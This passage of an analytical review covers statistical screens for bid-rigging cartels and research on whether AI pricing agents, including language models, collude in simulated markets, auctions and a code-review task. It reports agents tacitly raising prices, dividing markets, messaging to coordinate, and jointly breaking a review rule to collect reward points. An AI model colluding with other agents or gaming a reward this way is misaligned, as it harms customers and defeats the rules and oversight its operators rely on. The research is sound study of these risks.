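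Huber and colleagues think a difference in the rules is the likely reason. Okinawa announced a maximum price and disqualified any firm that bid above it, which kept even honest bids close together. The coefficient of variation of bids averaged 4.6% in Okinawa's competitive tenders and 3.4% in Switzerland's collusive ones, so a classifier trained on Swiss data could easily mistake honest Okinawan bids for rigged ones.

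Centring corrects for this. The average coefficient over all the tenders was about 2.7% in Okinawa and 5.7% in Switzerland, so a coefficient of 4.6% is high for Okinawa but low for Switzerland. The ensemble's overall accuracy changed little, from 87% with all the original screens to 90% after centring in Okinawa, and from 86% to 85% in Switzerland. The improvement was mainly in the balance of errors in Okinawa.

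An authority may find it hard to repeat this success in a market it knows nothing about. Roughly half of the tenders in both samples were collusive, so the two averages were comparable. If cartels had rigged every tender in a new market, the average would reflect collusion, and centring would make rigged tenders look ordinary. In a market without collusion, centring could make tenders with more tightly bunched bids look suspicious. To choose the right average, the authority would need some idea of how much collusion there was, which is what it is trying to find out.

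### Seventy-three European cartels

The Swiss and Okinawan cartels all used cover bids in construction tenders. *Public procurement cartels* (Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) covers a much more varied group of 73 cartels from Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. It compares 6,548 contracts that the convicted firms won during the cartels with 9,068 they won afterwards.

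The public records for most of these countries did not include the prices of losing bids, so Fazekas and colleagues could not measure how close together the bids were. Instead, they used measures such as the number of bids, the ratio of the final price to the buyer's estimate, the use of subcontractors, and how many different buyers a firm sold to. They also checked whether the first digits of contract prices followed Benford's law, which predicts that in many kinds of data more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit.

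Some cartels keep members out of a tender, while others submit many losing bids to make it look competitive. The best-performing classifier therefore predicted a high risk for firms whose tenders attracted very few bids, and an even higher risk for those whose tenders attracted very many. A rule that flagged only one of these extremes would miss the cartels that used the other tactic.

Fazekas and colleagues tested four types of classifier in three increasingly difficult ways. The table gives the range of results. The last column is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen collusive contract higher than a randomly chosen competitive one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

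| Contracts used for testing | Accuracy | Competitive contracts wrongly flagged | Probability of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other contracts from cartels used in training | 76–84% | 12–18% | 0.73–0.90 |
| Contracts from cartels not used in training | 71–72% | 35–43% | 0.59–0.71 |
| Contracts from a country not used in training | 69–71% | 20–30% | 0.54–0.60 |

Screens trained and tested on a single cartel were 93–97% accurate. Such a screen could help an authority that has already found a cartel identify other contracts the cartel rigged. But an authority looking for an unknown cartel should expect results more like those in the second row.

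An accuracy of around 70% is also less impressive than it sounds, because labelling every contract competitive would be correct for 58% of the contracts in the data, or 63% if each country counted equally. Fazekas and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned patterns that hold across countries, but the ranking scores for unfamiliar countries are only slightly better than chance, which is weak support for that conclusion.

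The random forest also scored about 3.3 million contracts for which it is unknown whether firms colluded. It gave 41% of them a probability of collusion above one half, and Fazekas and colleagues conclude that potentially collusive firms won about a third of all contracts. But the same type of classifier wrongly flagged 43% of competitive contracts when the cartel was not in its training data. At that error rate, it would flag about as many contracts in an economy with no cartels, so the result can't be used to estimate how common bid rigging is.

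### When honest outsiders bid

Many cartels are incomplete, meaning that honest outsiders bid against them. In the earlier example, an outsider's $1.4 million bid replaced the highest cover bid. That change lowers the probability of collusion under the two-input formula from 89% to 29%, so the classifier would miss the cartel.

*Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) reports that accuracy in earlier Swiss work fell from 84% for complete cartels to 61–77% for incomplete ones. One remedy is to calculate the screens for every subgroup of bids in a tender. The tender with the outsider contains five groups of four bids. The group without the outsider has a coefficient of variation of 2.6%, while the other four range from 5.4% to 6.7%. In the competitive example, the lowest coefficient for any group is 6.2%, so a classifier that uses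 the lowest value as an input can still separate the two tenders.

According to Imhof and colleagues, screening subgroups of bids improved accuracy by four to five percentage points, which was only part of the accuracy lost when bidders outside the cartel took part. One difficulty is that a large honest tender will often contain a few similar bids by chance. Ten bids form 210 groups of four, and the most tightly bunched group may look like a cartel.

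Close bids are harder to attribute to chance when the same firms submit them in many tenders. In *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, Imhof and Wallimann (2021) therefore classified groups of three firms instead of individual tenders. For each trio that had bid together in at least three tenders, they discarded all other firms' bids, calculated the screens from the remaining three bids in each tender, and summarised the results across tenders. Their classifiers were correct for 92–95% of trios in Okinawa, 87–91% in Switzerland and 85–90% in Italy. The Italian result is notable because the auctions there used an average of the bids to choose the winner, so the lowest bid did not automatically win.

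Unlike the basic screens, this method needs to know who submitted each bid. The test was also easier than a real search, because half of the trios consisted entirely of cartel members and half entirely of competing firms. A market with 20 firms, four of which collude, has 1,140 possible trios. Only four of these consist entirely of colluders, while 560 are entirely honest. If every trio has met in enough auctions to test, a 10% error rate would wrongly flag about 56 honest trios. The remaining 576 trios mix colluders with honest firms, and the published error rates don't cover them. An investigator could reduce the problem by looking for larger groups in which every trio is suspicious.

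### Linking tenders that share bidders

The graph network that Imhof and colleagues developed also uses bidders' identities, but it classifies tenders. It treats each tender as a point in a network and links tenders with similar sets of bidders. The strength of a link depends on this formula:

similarity = number of bidders in both tenders ÷ number of different bidders in the two tenders combined

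If firms A, B, C and D bid for one road and B, C, D and E for another, the tenders share three of the five firms, so their similarity is 0.6. The program reduces this figure if the tenders were far apart in time. It then combines each tender's screens with those of its neighbours, giving more weight to the closest ones. A rigged tender that looks competitive by itself may still get a high score if the same firms submitted suspicious bids the month before.

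Imhof and colleagues tested the method on markets left out of the training data. Average accuracy was 91% across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa. It fell to 84% when they added markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden, still 10 percentage points higher than an ensemble that assessed each tender separately.

In an American milk market, the network performed poorly because bid rigging had barely changed the distribution of bids. Linking tenders can strengthen a weak signal, but it can't help if the screens contain no signal. In a Californian market where no court had found collusion, the network classified 94–99% of tenders as competitive. If the market really was honest, the false positive rate was 1–6%. But a network that was bad at detecting collusion would also classify most tenders as competitive, so this result doesn't show how often the network misses collusion.

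### Which cartels get into the training data

A classifier can learn only from detected cartels. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, cite estimates that a cartel has around a 10–20% chance per year of being detected and convicted. Fazekas and colleagues warn that known cases may be a biased sample, because more sophisticated cartels are harder to catch.

This bias can make a classifier look much better than it is. Suppose there are 100 careless cartels and 100 careful ones, and the authorities have caught 40 of the careless ones and five of the careful ones. A classifier that recognises 90% of careless cartels and 30% of careful ones would recognise 83% of the 45 known cartels, but only 53% of the 155 still undiscovered.

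New examples of collusion may also become scarcer, because many come from firms that confess in return for leniency. The OECD reports that leniency applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020.

The competitive labels are doubtful too, because researchers usually assume that firms stopped colluding when the authorities intervened. Japan's suppliers of pre-stressed concrete seem to have kept colluding for some time afterwards. In Okinawa, Huber and colleagues treated tenders as competitive if they came after the law changed in January 2006 and a punished firm took part. But when they applied their classifiers to the unlabelled tenders, firms in the north of the prefecture stood out, and bidding there had hardly changed even after the punishments. If some of the tenders labelled competitive were like these, the classifiers were trained on mislabelled rigged tenders.

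Some auctions are also wrongly labelled as collusive. The Okinawan cartel failed to agree on at least one tender, and its members competed for it. Fazekas and colleagues could rarely match court records to individual contracts, so they labelled as collusive every contract the convicted firms won during the cartel period, including those for unrelated products.

Huber and Imhof reversed 15% of the labels at random, and accuracy fell from 84% to 73–74%. Most of that drop probably comes from scoring the classifier against wrong labels. A classifier that is right 84% of the time would match about 74% of the labels if 15% of them were wrong (0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.15). Random errors therefore seem to do little damage to the classifier itself. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If careful cartels were labelled as honest, the classifier would learn to ignore them, and the test would count each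 one it missed as a success.

### A cartel that bid like competitors

The Ticino cartel shows how well a cartel can imitate competition. According to Imhof and colleagues, its members had a written agreement of thirteen articles and met every week. They gave contracts to firms with little other work and, particularly for smaller jobs, to firms close to the site. Each firm calculated its own bid before the meeting and raised it if it was below the agreed price. Members who broke the rules risked losing their supply of asphalt.

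The winning bids and the order of the losing ones therefore followed the firms' costs, much as they would under competition. Bajari and Ye's tests for independence and exchangeability produced many false negatives when Imhof and colleagues applied them. Yet Imhof and colleagues estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%.

The buyers' cost estimates were little help in detecting the cartel, because the engineers who made them had grown used to its prices. Bids closely matched or exceeded the estimates while the cartel operated, but after it collapsed, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below them.

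It is unclear whether the cartel intended to fool any tests. Imhof and colleagues describe the imitation as deliberate, but a cartel also earns more by giving each job to the firm that can do it most cheaply. The cartel began in 1999, four years before Bajari and Ye published their tests. It may have passed them as a by-product of running efficiently, without giving up any profit.

The disguise was also incomplete, because the cartel's bids were still much closer together than bids in the same market after it ended. The simple screens therefore detected what the cost-based tests missed. Cost-based tests can also detect what screens miss. Porter and Zona found suspicious patterns in the Ohio dairies' bids by modelling costs, whereas the graph network failed in a milk market because the spread of the bids showed no sign of collusion. Cartels find it harder to imitate competition when an authority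 uses both kinds of test.

### What it costs to hide

A cartel that knew about both screens could try to make its bids realistic in every respect. Huber and colleagues consider one whose members all work out honest bids and then raise them together. If every bid in the competitive example rose by 20%, the buyer would pay $200,000 more, but the coefficient of variation would still be 8.4% and the relative difference 0.35, because both measure bids only in proportion to one another. An independent cost estimate might reveal the increase, but such estimates can drift upwards with the cartel's prices, as they did in Ticino, especially if the increase is gradual.

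Huber and colleagues reply that such a cartel would have to do far more work than the ones in Switzerland and Japan, which settled only the winner's bid. At the bid-preparation costs that Chassang and colleagues cite, four losing bidders who priced a $1 million road properly would together spend $88,000 to $156,000, or 44–78% of the $200,000 the cartel gained. Members could save that money by inventing a plausible spread of bids, but the order of the losing bids would then be unrelated to the bidders' costs, as it was on Long Island.

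More coordination also creates more evidence. Members have to exchange more information, and an investigator could discover any extra meeting or message, or a disgruntled employee could report it. The Ticino cartel's written rules kept its members compliant but also gave investigators an unusually complete description of how it worked.

Fazekas and colleagues add that some cartels may respond to better screening by accepting lower profit margins, which would be a partial victory for the public. This is plausible for screens that compare prices with an estimate, but less so for screens that measure only the spread of the bids, since a cartel can change the spread without lowering the winning price.

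Using many screens gives some protection against evasion. When Huber and Imhof removed the two most useful screens, accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%. But the cartels in that test had not tried to hide anything, and the remaining screens partly measured the same bunching of bids. A cartel that deliberately spread out its bids would change the values of many screens at once.

Authorities can also retrain their classifiers as they uncover new cases. Fazekas and colleagues recommend this because they expect cartels to learn from recent enforcement. Retraining will always lag somewhat behind new methods of collusion, because someone must discover a method by other means before it can enter the training data.

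There is little direct evidence that cartels have changed their behaviour in response to a particular screen. Fazekas and colleagues note that asphalt firms in Oklahoma submitted identical bids in the 1950s, while modern cartels use more complex strategies, but ordinary fear of investigators could explain that change. The OECD reports that many authorities keep their screens secret so that cartels can't adapt to them, and that even those that disclose a screen rarely publish its success rate. This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often the screens are wrong.

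## Do AI agents collude in markets, auctions and negotiations?

Firms that let AI programs set their prices may never have agreed on anything, so any collusion between the programs would usually be tacit. In simulated markets, researchers have often found that programs keep prices above the competitive benchmark, even when the programs could not communicate. The evidence from real markets is much more limited.

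### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learners set the prices in their two-seller market. The programs started with no information about costs, demand or each other. Each kept a table estimating the total profit, now and later, from charging each possible price in each situation, where a situation was defined only by the two prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 15 choices in each, so the table had 3,375 entries.

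After each round, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives next round's profit relative to this round's. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the entry for charging $1.70 is 5.00. If the program earns 0.304 and the best entry in the next situation is 5.20, the new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.304 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. The program usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random.

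Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and in each session the same programs played until their behaviour settled. They typically ended up charging somewhat less than a monopoly would, but far more than the competitive price. When a program cut its price, its rivals temporarily punished it. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial, and it persisted when sellers had different costs or demand changed randomly.

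The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. A shop that changed its prices once an hour would take 34 years to complete 300,000 rounds. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues treat the time scale as an open problem.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, using the prices that stations must report to a public database.

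They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, according to a summary with the same title by two of the study's authors, Clark and Ershov (2023). About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

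Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager who expects a profitable year may be more willing to pay for it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, which would take a station from 8 cents a litre to 9.2. This estimate could be wrong if brands changed their pricing policies in other ways at the same time.

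The software's effect on margins was much stronger where stations had competitors. If it raised margins only by predicting demand more accurately, stations with no local rival should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all of them had adopted the software than if none had. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues estimated smaller increases of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted, and found no change where only one had. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both versions found the largest increases where every rival used the software.

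This pattern fits tacit collusion. So does the finding that stations in fully automated markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. They also do not know whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If the stations did, the supplier might have been coordinating their prices, which would be a different problem from separate programs learning to collude.

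### Language models that set prices

A large language model doesn't need years of practice in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the pricing task that Calvano and colleagues had given to Q-learners. They have since extended the study, most recently in August 2026.

In each of 300 rounds, each LLM agent received its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and up to 100 rounds of history, including its rival's prices. It could also read its own notes from the previous round. It did not receive the demand formula, and the instructions did not mention that the rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

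Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, both of which told each agent to maximise the user's profit "in the long run". One version added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other added that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. They ran each version 21 times, with both sellers using the same one.

Prices exceeded the competitive benchmark with both versions. With the first, profits were close to those of a monopoly, though some pairs charged more than a monopoly would. With the second, the average price over the last 50 rounds was $1.69, and average profits gave a profit index of about 0.55. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each version whether lower prices attract customers, all of them said yes, so the difference did not arise from only the second group knowing this.

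A seller could easily write either version without meaning to collude, and the effect of such wording on prices is hard to guess. Economic theory predicts that impatient sellers collude less, so the researchers rewrote the second version to say that earlier profit was better than later profit, but the average price in 12 runs was again $1.69. Asking the model about its intentions would not have helped either, because ChatGPT told them in October 2024 that it would not lead a user into collusion.

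In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with the newer GPT-5.2. Over 21 runs, the average price was $1.79, above the competitive price of $1.47 but below the monopoly price of $1.92. The profit index was about 0.43. It would have been about 0.89 if every seller had steadily charged $1.79, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers or over time. The median price was $1.72, which suggests that a few very high prices pulled up the average. GPT-5.2 earned less of the available extra profit than GPT-4 had with the same instructions.

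### Low bids and divided markets

Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in auctions where two agents bid for an item worth the same to both and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. They again used two sets of instructions, with 12 runs of each. When the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, so the seller received only about 77% of that value. When the instructions instead stressed that higher bids win more often, each bidder's average profit fell to 0.6%, and the seller received almost the full value.

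Firms can also collude by dividing up products or regions so that each has a part of the market to itself. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with two firms that could each make two products. Both firms ran on the same model, and they chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The price of each product followed from the total supply:

price = 100 − (units sold by both firms ÷ 2)

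In the main version, one firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. Under competition, each firm would sell about 47 units of the product it made more cheaply and 27 of the other, all at $63.33 a unit, and earn about $1,444 a round. If each firm made only the product it made more cheaply, it would sell 60 units at $70 a unit and earn $1,800 a round.

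A firm in a divided market could earn an extra $200 in a round by selling 20 units of the other product, which would push the price down to $60 and cost its rival $600. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, though, neither firm returned to a product it had given up. Customers' total benefit, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid, was 27% lower than under competition. Perfect collusion would have reduced it by 33%.

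Lin and colleagues tested six models from four companies over 50 rounds, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be. They also ran GPT-4.1 five times at each of three randomness settings, both with these costs and with equal ones. Many of the models divided the market, but only a few restricted production enough to hurt customers. Agents still specialised when the cost difference was only $1.

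The agents had no way to talk to each other, but their instructions may have encouraged specialisation. These included advice that making very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if it raised profit, especially when costs were high. A firm that follows this advice may stop making its expensive product without expecting anything in return. Lin and colleagues infer that each firm understood the other would retaliate, because neither resumed making the product it had dropped, but a firm that had stopped experimenting would not have resumed either.

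### Sellers that can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied a market in which five buyers and five sellers, all LLM agents, traded metal for 30 rounds. In each round, buyers submitted bids, sellers submitted asking prices, and a trade took place whenever a bid was at least as high as an ask. A lot was worth $100 to a buyer and $80 to a seller. The researchers ran 20 sessions, and in ten of them sellers could discuss their plans by messaging one another.

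The sellers who could exchange messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike over time. Their private reasoning, as scored by another language model, also contained many more attempts to coordinate. The effect on actual trades was less clear.

| Condition (GPT-4.1 sellers) | Average trade price | Total profit of all sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
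| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a warning that a regulator was watching | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk seem to have tried to collude, but not very effectively. They charged about $3 more but earned less, because they sold less. Judging by the figures, they made very roughly 43 trades out of a possible 150, compared with about 79 when sellers couldn't talk. The profit estimates are imprecise, but they show no sign that the sellers gained over the whole session. Agrawal and colleagues did find that, by the end, the sellers were turning more of their high asking prices into profit.

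The high prices under pressure from the chief executive are also weak evidence of collusion. In the message, the chief executive told sellers that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades and would shut down any agent that failed to keep its margins healthy. A seller judged on its average price has a reason to refuse low bids whatever the other sellers do.

With five buyers who value the good at $100 and five sellers who value it at $80, all ten could trade at any price from $80 to $100. Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price, but a higher price such as $96 might result from collusion among the sellers or just from tougher bargaining.

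Fish and colleagues mention another case in which communication may have mattered more. In 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran a simulated vending-machine business in which language models could message each other and did so to collude. Such messages would be far easier to recognise as collusion than a high price. But the pricing and market-division experiments show that LLM agents can raise prices or specialise without sending any messages.

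### More sellers and different sellers

Most of these experiments pitted two copies of the same model against each other, but real markets may have more competitors, using different software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether collusion would survive under those conditions. Their agents used a version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same market as Calvano and colleagues. Patient agents were told to value next round's profit at 95% of this round's. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. They ended a run early and counted it as converged if prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

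Groups of two patient agents raised prices by 22%, groups of three by 36%, groups of four by 11% and groups of five by only 3%. Groups of two took an average of 195 rounds to converge and groups of four took 542, while groups of five never converged.

These percentages understate how far the larger groups raised prices above the competitive level, because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) puts it at about $1.37 for three sellers in the same market.

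| Patient sellers | Average price | Increase over $1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Increase over that price | Profit index at the average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | 0.36 |

*(The last three columns follow from the demand formula. The index assumes that every seller charged the average price.)*

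Five sellers therefore still charged about 15% more than they would have under competition. The true figure may be higher, because Keppo and colleagues report only the lowest final-round price for groups that never converged. Collusion weakened with more than three sellers, but it is less clear that it disappeared. The three sellers' price of $2.00 is exactly what a monopoly would charge, but three copies of one model might also settle on it simply because it is a round number.

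Differences between the two sellers also affected prices. When a patient agent faced one that cared only about the current round, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. When only one of two patient agents could see its rival's past prices, they were 7% above it. Pairing the model with a smaller version of itself made little difference to the final price, which was still 21% above the competitive level, but the agents took more than twice as long to converge.

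Keppo and colleagues also paired LLM agents with Q-learners that had already trained against each other. These pairs never converged. The lower of the two final prices averaged 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning, and 8% above it when the Q-learner kept learning. Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing the two kinds of program ends coordination. But convergence measures whether prices are stable and similar, not whether they are high. Two agents that cared only about the current round also converged, at the competitive price, and the pair with unequal access to data converged at less than 8% above it.

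Results from one model may not carry over to another. Keppo and colleagues repeated some conditions five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, far above the monopoly price. At that price, the profit index would be only about 0.14. Two agents that cared only about the current round charged $1.05, barely more than cost, and would have earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. Neither pair priced well, so the patient agents' high price may be due as much to bad judgement as to collusion.

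Lee and Park tested nine models in the same market with two and three sellers. All three commercial models kept prices above the competitive level when a third seller joined. Together with Keppo and colleagues' results, this suggests that adding a third competitor does little to keep prices competitive.

### Taking away the reward or the partner

A competition authority that breaks up a cartel hopes that its members will compete. Q-learners often stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to one particular partner. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether LLM agents also stop, though its setting had no prices or customers.

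Two agents repeatedly checked each other's code. Under the rules, an agent could accept its partner's code only after reading the complete record of how the partner had tested it. These records never fit into the short messages the agents could send, so the only way to obey was to reject everything. But agents earned points for judging correctly whether the code was sound, and accepting it usually earned them points. Cahyono counted a case as collusion when both agents accepted.

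This is looser than collusion between competitors. The agents broke a rule together, but the work they accepted was often good, so it isn't obvious that anyone lost by it. The design can still test what keeps a shared habit going. Cahyono saved the histories of 15 colluding pairs for each of three models, then restarted each history with one thing changed. The study included 1,325 runs.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
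|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted, reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Both accepted after a notice that the reward had ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Both accepted after the reward ended and both lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Old agent accepted a new partner's work, no reward | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| New partner accepted the old agent's work, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents did not reliably stop breaking the rule together when the reward ended, but they did when both agents' memories were erased. When there was no reward, replacing one agent also stopped the joint violations because the new agent followed the rule, though the old agent usually kept breaking it.

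If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to break the rule too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, even when both agents were new. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

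If pricing agents behaved the same way, replacing one seller's software would do little to stop collusion as long as the other seller's software kept its memory and high prices stayed profitable. This is only a guess, because Cahyono also tried a pricing market and a double auction, and neither produced a usable test. New agents in those markets had no competitive behavior to return to, so high prices might have appeared even without the earlier collusion.

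### Negotiations and live marketplaces

There is much less evidence about negotiation than about pricing, where several teams have tested different models in the same simulated market. The double auction is the closest to a negotiation, because its buyers were also LLM agents and either side could hold out for a better price. But the sellers' messages went only to other sellers, and the traders had only the price to settle. A supply contract might also cover quality, delivery dates and penalties, and an agent could use any of these terms to favour a rival.

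Collusion is also harder to define in negotiations. A buyer and a seller who reach a deal that suits them both are just trading. Collusion might involve two suppliers' agents that negotiate separately with the same buyer and both refuse to go below the same price. To recognise it, an investigator would need to know what price each supplier would have accepted on its own, and the double auction shows that this price can vary widely even without collusion.

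*Institutional AI* (2026) cites Affonso's work on "vertical tacit collusion" in online marketplaces where AI agents shop for people. A platform and its sellers can separately learn strategies that together exploit the shopping agents' biases. The platform and the sellers aren't competitors, so this falls outside the usual meaning of collusion, but consumers lose in much the same way.

Companies have begun to use language models in real pricing. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a 2026 study which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could better pricing or the kinds of firm that adopt such tools early. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that these uses of language models were too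 recent to have produced much public data.

Researchers also need to know which sellers use which software, so more data may not be enough. In Germany, they had to infer this from changes in how petrol stations set their prices. Sellers are unlikely to volunteer the information. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises its clients not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might see this as a way of communicating with competitors.

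## Do poker and auction screens work on AI agents?

Few researchers have run these screens on AI agents. Mazrooei and colleagues tested collusion tables on game-playing programs, but they had built some of those programs to collude. Studies of Q-learners and LLM agents have mostly compared prices or profits with a competitive benchmark instead. Of the screens, the test for correlated bids has been studied most on AI agents. For the others, the main evidence is whether agents behave as the screens assume.

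### Looking for cover bids

The coefficient of variation and the relative difference detect cartels whose losing members submit cover bids. Tacit colluders haven't chosen a winner, so none of them needs to pretend to compete. Fish and colleagues ran auctions with two bidders and settled ties by a random draw. The relative difference can't be calculated for these auctions because there is only one losing bid. Close bids would not be suspicious, because competition would push both up to the item's full value.

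A test for bids that no competitive firm would make is more promising. Suppose both agents settle on a bid of 77% of the item's value. Each wins half the time and makes an average profit of 11.5% of the value. By bidding 78%, either agent could win every time and make 22%. Staying at 77% is therefore suspicious, but a program that had never tried 78% would do the same. Chassang and colleagues could argue that Japanese builders had bid often enough to learn from their mistakes, which is harder to assume of a new program.

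This test also requires the analyst to know what the item is worth. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulation in which a related audit failed to detect collusion among Q-learning sellers. The auditor didn't know the sellers' costs, and the prices would have been competitive if those costs had been higher.

Unusually steady prices are another traditional warning sign, but in most simulated markets costs never change, so competitive prices would be steady too. Colluding programs also don't always settle on a price. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), pricing programs based on neural networks earned as much as perfect colluders while their prices moved up and down. In the four-seller markets of *Who Leads and Who Collects*, two sellers running GPT-5-nano kept prices from settling, whichever model the other two used.

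A screen could instead look for a change in prices over time. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), the learning programs first priced competitively, then gradually raised their prices together. The paper suggests that regulators could watch for this kind of increase, but leaves the idea for future work. Such a screen may not help with language models, which can start with high prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Gemini opened with the highest price of the four models and settled at the highest price too. A market like that might have no competitive period to compare against.

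### Collusion tables outside poker

A collusion table needs a value function and someone who loses. In Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, the customers lose, and the values can be calculated from the demand formula. Suppose both sellers charge the competitive price of $1.473. Seller A raises its price to the monopoly level of $1.925, and then B does the same.

| Effect on | of A's price rise | of B's price rise |
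|---|---|---|
| A | −0.105 | +0.219 |
| B | +0.145 | −0.030 |
| Customers | −0.125 | −0.263 |

*(Dollars per potential buyer in each period, calculated from the demand formula. The customers' row shows the change in the difference between what the products are worth to them and what they pay.)*

The sellers gain 0.229 between them, and customers lose 0.388. Each seller's price increase hurts that seller and helps the other, just as partners in poker sacrifice chips for each other. But any price increase helps a seller's rivals, including one that follows a rise in costs, so an analyst would have to allow for costs before treating the pattern as suspicious.

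The marginal impact score, which compares a player's effect on the partner with the effect on everyone else, could miss collusion completely here. If four sellers offer equally similar products at the same price, a price rise by one helps the other three equally. Every pair would score zero, even if all four colluded perfectly. The score would be more useful where an agent can favour a particular rival, for example by staying out of an auction or giving up a product.

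The value function is also harder to choose than in poker. The table above includes only one period's profits. To include later profits, the analyst has to predict how rivals will respond. If the analyst learns those responses from a market that is already collusive, the benchmark will include punishment for price cuts as normal behavior.

An investigator who starts with the most profitable seller might also miss the one raising the price. In the mixed markets of *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Gemini tended to raise the price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took more of the customers.

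### Training without confirmed cases

Imhof and Wallimann could train and test their classifiers because they knew which firms had rigged bids in their data from three countries. No such data exists for LLM agents that set prices, and Keppo and colleagues noted that the use of these agents is still very recent.

Researchers could simulate thousands of examples, but they would have to decide which ones to label as collusion. If they labelled every market with high prices as collusive, the classifier would learn to recognise high prices, including those set by programs that price badly. If they labelled only agents that they had told to collude, it might learn to recognise agents that follow such instructions and miss those that collude tacitly.

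The results might not carry over to other models either. When four copies of one model competed in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT-5-nano none. The GPT sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove away too many customers, not because they competed hard. A classifier trained on Claude could be as badly calibrated for GPT as the Swiss one was for Okinawa, and the problem could return whenever a company updated its model.

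### Two agents, one model

Tests that use only one bidder's record can miss coordination between bidders. A test for correlated residuals compares pairs of bidders, and it requires neither cover bids nor confirmed cases of collusion. But agents that run on the same model may produce correlated residuals without colluding.

In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect. They gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different sets of instructions, which made 60 agents. All the agents bid on the same artificial orders, for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). The researchers predicted each agent's bids from features of the order, such as its size and urgency, and compared the differences between the actual and predicted bids across agents. They repeated this with increasingly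 thorough predictions.

| What the prediction allowed for | Average correlation, same model | Average correlation, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six order features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| All six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
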